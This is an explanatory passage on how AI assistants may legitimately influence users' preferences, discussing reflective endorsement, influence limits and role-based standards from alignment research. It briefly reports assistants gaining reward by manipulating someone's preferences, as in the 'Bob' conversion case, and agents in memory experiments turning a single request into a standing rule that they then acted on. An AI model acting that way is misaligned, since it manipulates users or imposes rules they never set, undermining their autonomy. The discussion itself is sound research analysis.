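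No formula based only on this mathematical structure can always give the right answer. Diana is tired and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once energised she is glad of the nudges. Her case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. To treat the two cases differently, an assistant needs information that the rewards leave out, such as whether it changed the person's mind by misleading them.

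### Endorsement on reflection

People can want something and wish they didn't. This suggests asking which of their preferences they would endorse on reflection.

The idea works best when preferences change through learning. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that an assistant could then aim for what the person would want if they were better informed. If someone watches videos because they wrongly believe it helps them sleep, the assistant can act on what they would want without that belief. But the person who has come to want three hours instead of half an hour may not have learnt anything. In that case, neither preference is better informed, so more information doesn't help to choose between them.

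More ambitious versions use the preferences an ideal observer would have, or those we would have if we knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can reach these conditions, so we cannot collect choices made under them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a more practical test. It measures how strongly the person, at the end of a period of interaction, would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. An assistant's policy is acceptable only if this dissatisfaction stays below a limit. However, the test has the same weakness as final reward. Someone used to three hours of videos may look back with no regret because the habit has changed their standards.

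Kanwal and Tran combine this test with limits on how far, and how fast, an assistant may move someone's preferences away from where a baseline policy would have taken them. Other constraints cover false beliefs and conflict between short-term wants and long-term values. When the assistant is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. Kanwal and Tran want to permit some influence because they consider ParetoUD so conservative that an assistant following it would often do nothing.

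The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is no intervention, helping the video watcher to stop counts against the limit on the assistant's influence, while leaving them watching does not. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this baseline is insufficient for problems such as addiction. They leave others to choose the baseline, the limits and the measure of preference change, and they report no experiments.

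What people say on reflection is more informative when it goes against their habit. If someone used to watching for three hours says they wish they didn't watch at all, the habit is unlikely to be the reason. If they say they are content, the reason could be the habit or a considered judgement. Even a stated wish to stop is not conclusive, because people may say it only because they think they should stop.

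### Abandoning preferences as the standard

Tan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should be held to standards suited to its role, rather than aimed at satisfying preferences. They point out that people form preferences from their values and reasons, and that even well-informed preferences can conflict over time. In their view, much current training already applies such standards. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally like to receive.

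For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that does not assume it knows exactly what someone wants. It helps them make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and may put their values ahead of an immediate request. It lets those values develop without manipulating them, and considers other people's interests. With the video watcher, it might ask what they want from their evenings, explain how viewing tends to increase, offer to set a limit, and accept their decision.

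This ideal may seem to assume an answer to the original question. Tan and colleagues want the assistant to allow values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but the difficulty was deciding which ways are acceptable. They reply that society will have to decide collectively. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a unifying theory of changing selves. Both replies seem reasonable for designing an assistant, although they give little guidance on disputed cases.

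An observer who accepts this view can still infer rewards, but would treat them as evidence about the person instead of something to maximise. Tan and colleagues allow reward learning for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade considerations off against each other.

### Does it matter who caused the change?

Changes that people make to their own preferences usually deserve more deference than changes an assistant causes, because people bear the consequences and may have wanted the change. Tan and colleagues mention someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better. An assistant may earn a higher reward by changing someone's preferences, as with Bob, so the person's later satisfaction is weaker evidence that the change was good for them.

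The case for deference is weaker when people don't foresee the change in their preferences, and weaker still when someone else has designed their surroundings to cause it. The video watcher chooses to watch each evening, but the company may have designed the service to make them want to watch more.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person's preferences would have developed if the AI system had done nothing. Whether the video habit counts as influence therefore depends on which system we imagine doing nothing. If it is a separate assistant on the person's phone, the habit would have formed anyway, so it counts as natural. If it is the video service, the habit would not have formed, so it counts as influence. Neither classification shows whether the habit is good for the person.

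Kanwal and Tran distinguish an AI system's actions from the design of the interaction around them, such as how options are presented. A company could study the effect of the system's actions by randomly giving users either a feed in date order or one chosen by an algorithm. Any difference in how much the two groups come to want the service would be due to the algorithm. But the experiment would not show whether the increase shared by both groups came from the users' own choices or from the short-video format.

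Software agents that work for someone need a different standard. In the memory experiments described earlier, agents turned a single request into a standing rule and then acted on it. The agents helped cause that change, but the user has no reason to defer to it, because the notes were supposed to record what the user wanted. An agent's settled preferences might deserve weight if the agent had interests of its own, which those experiments did not test.
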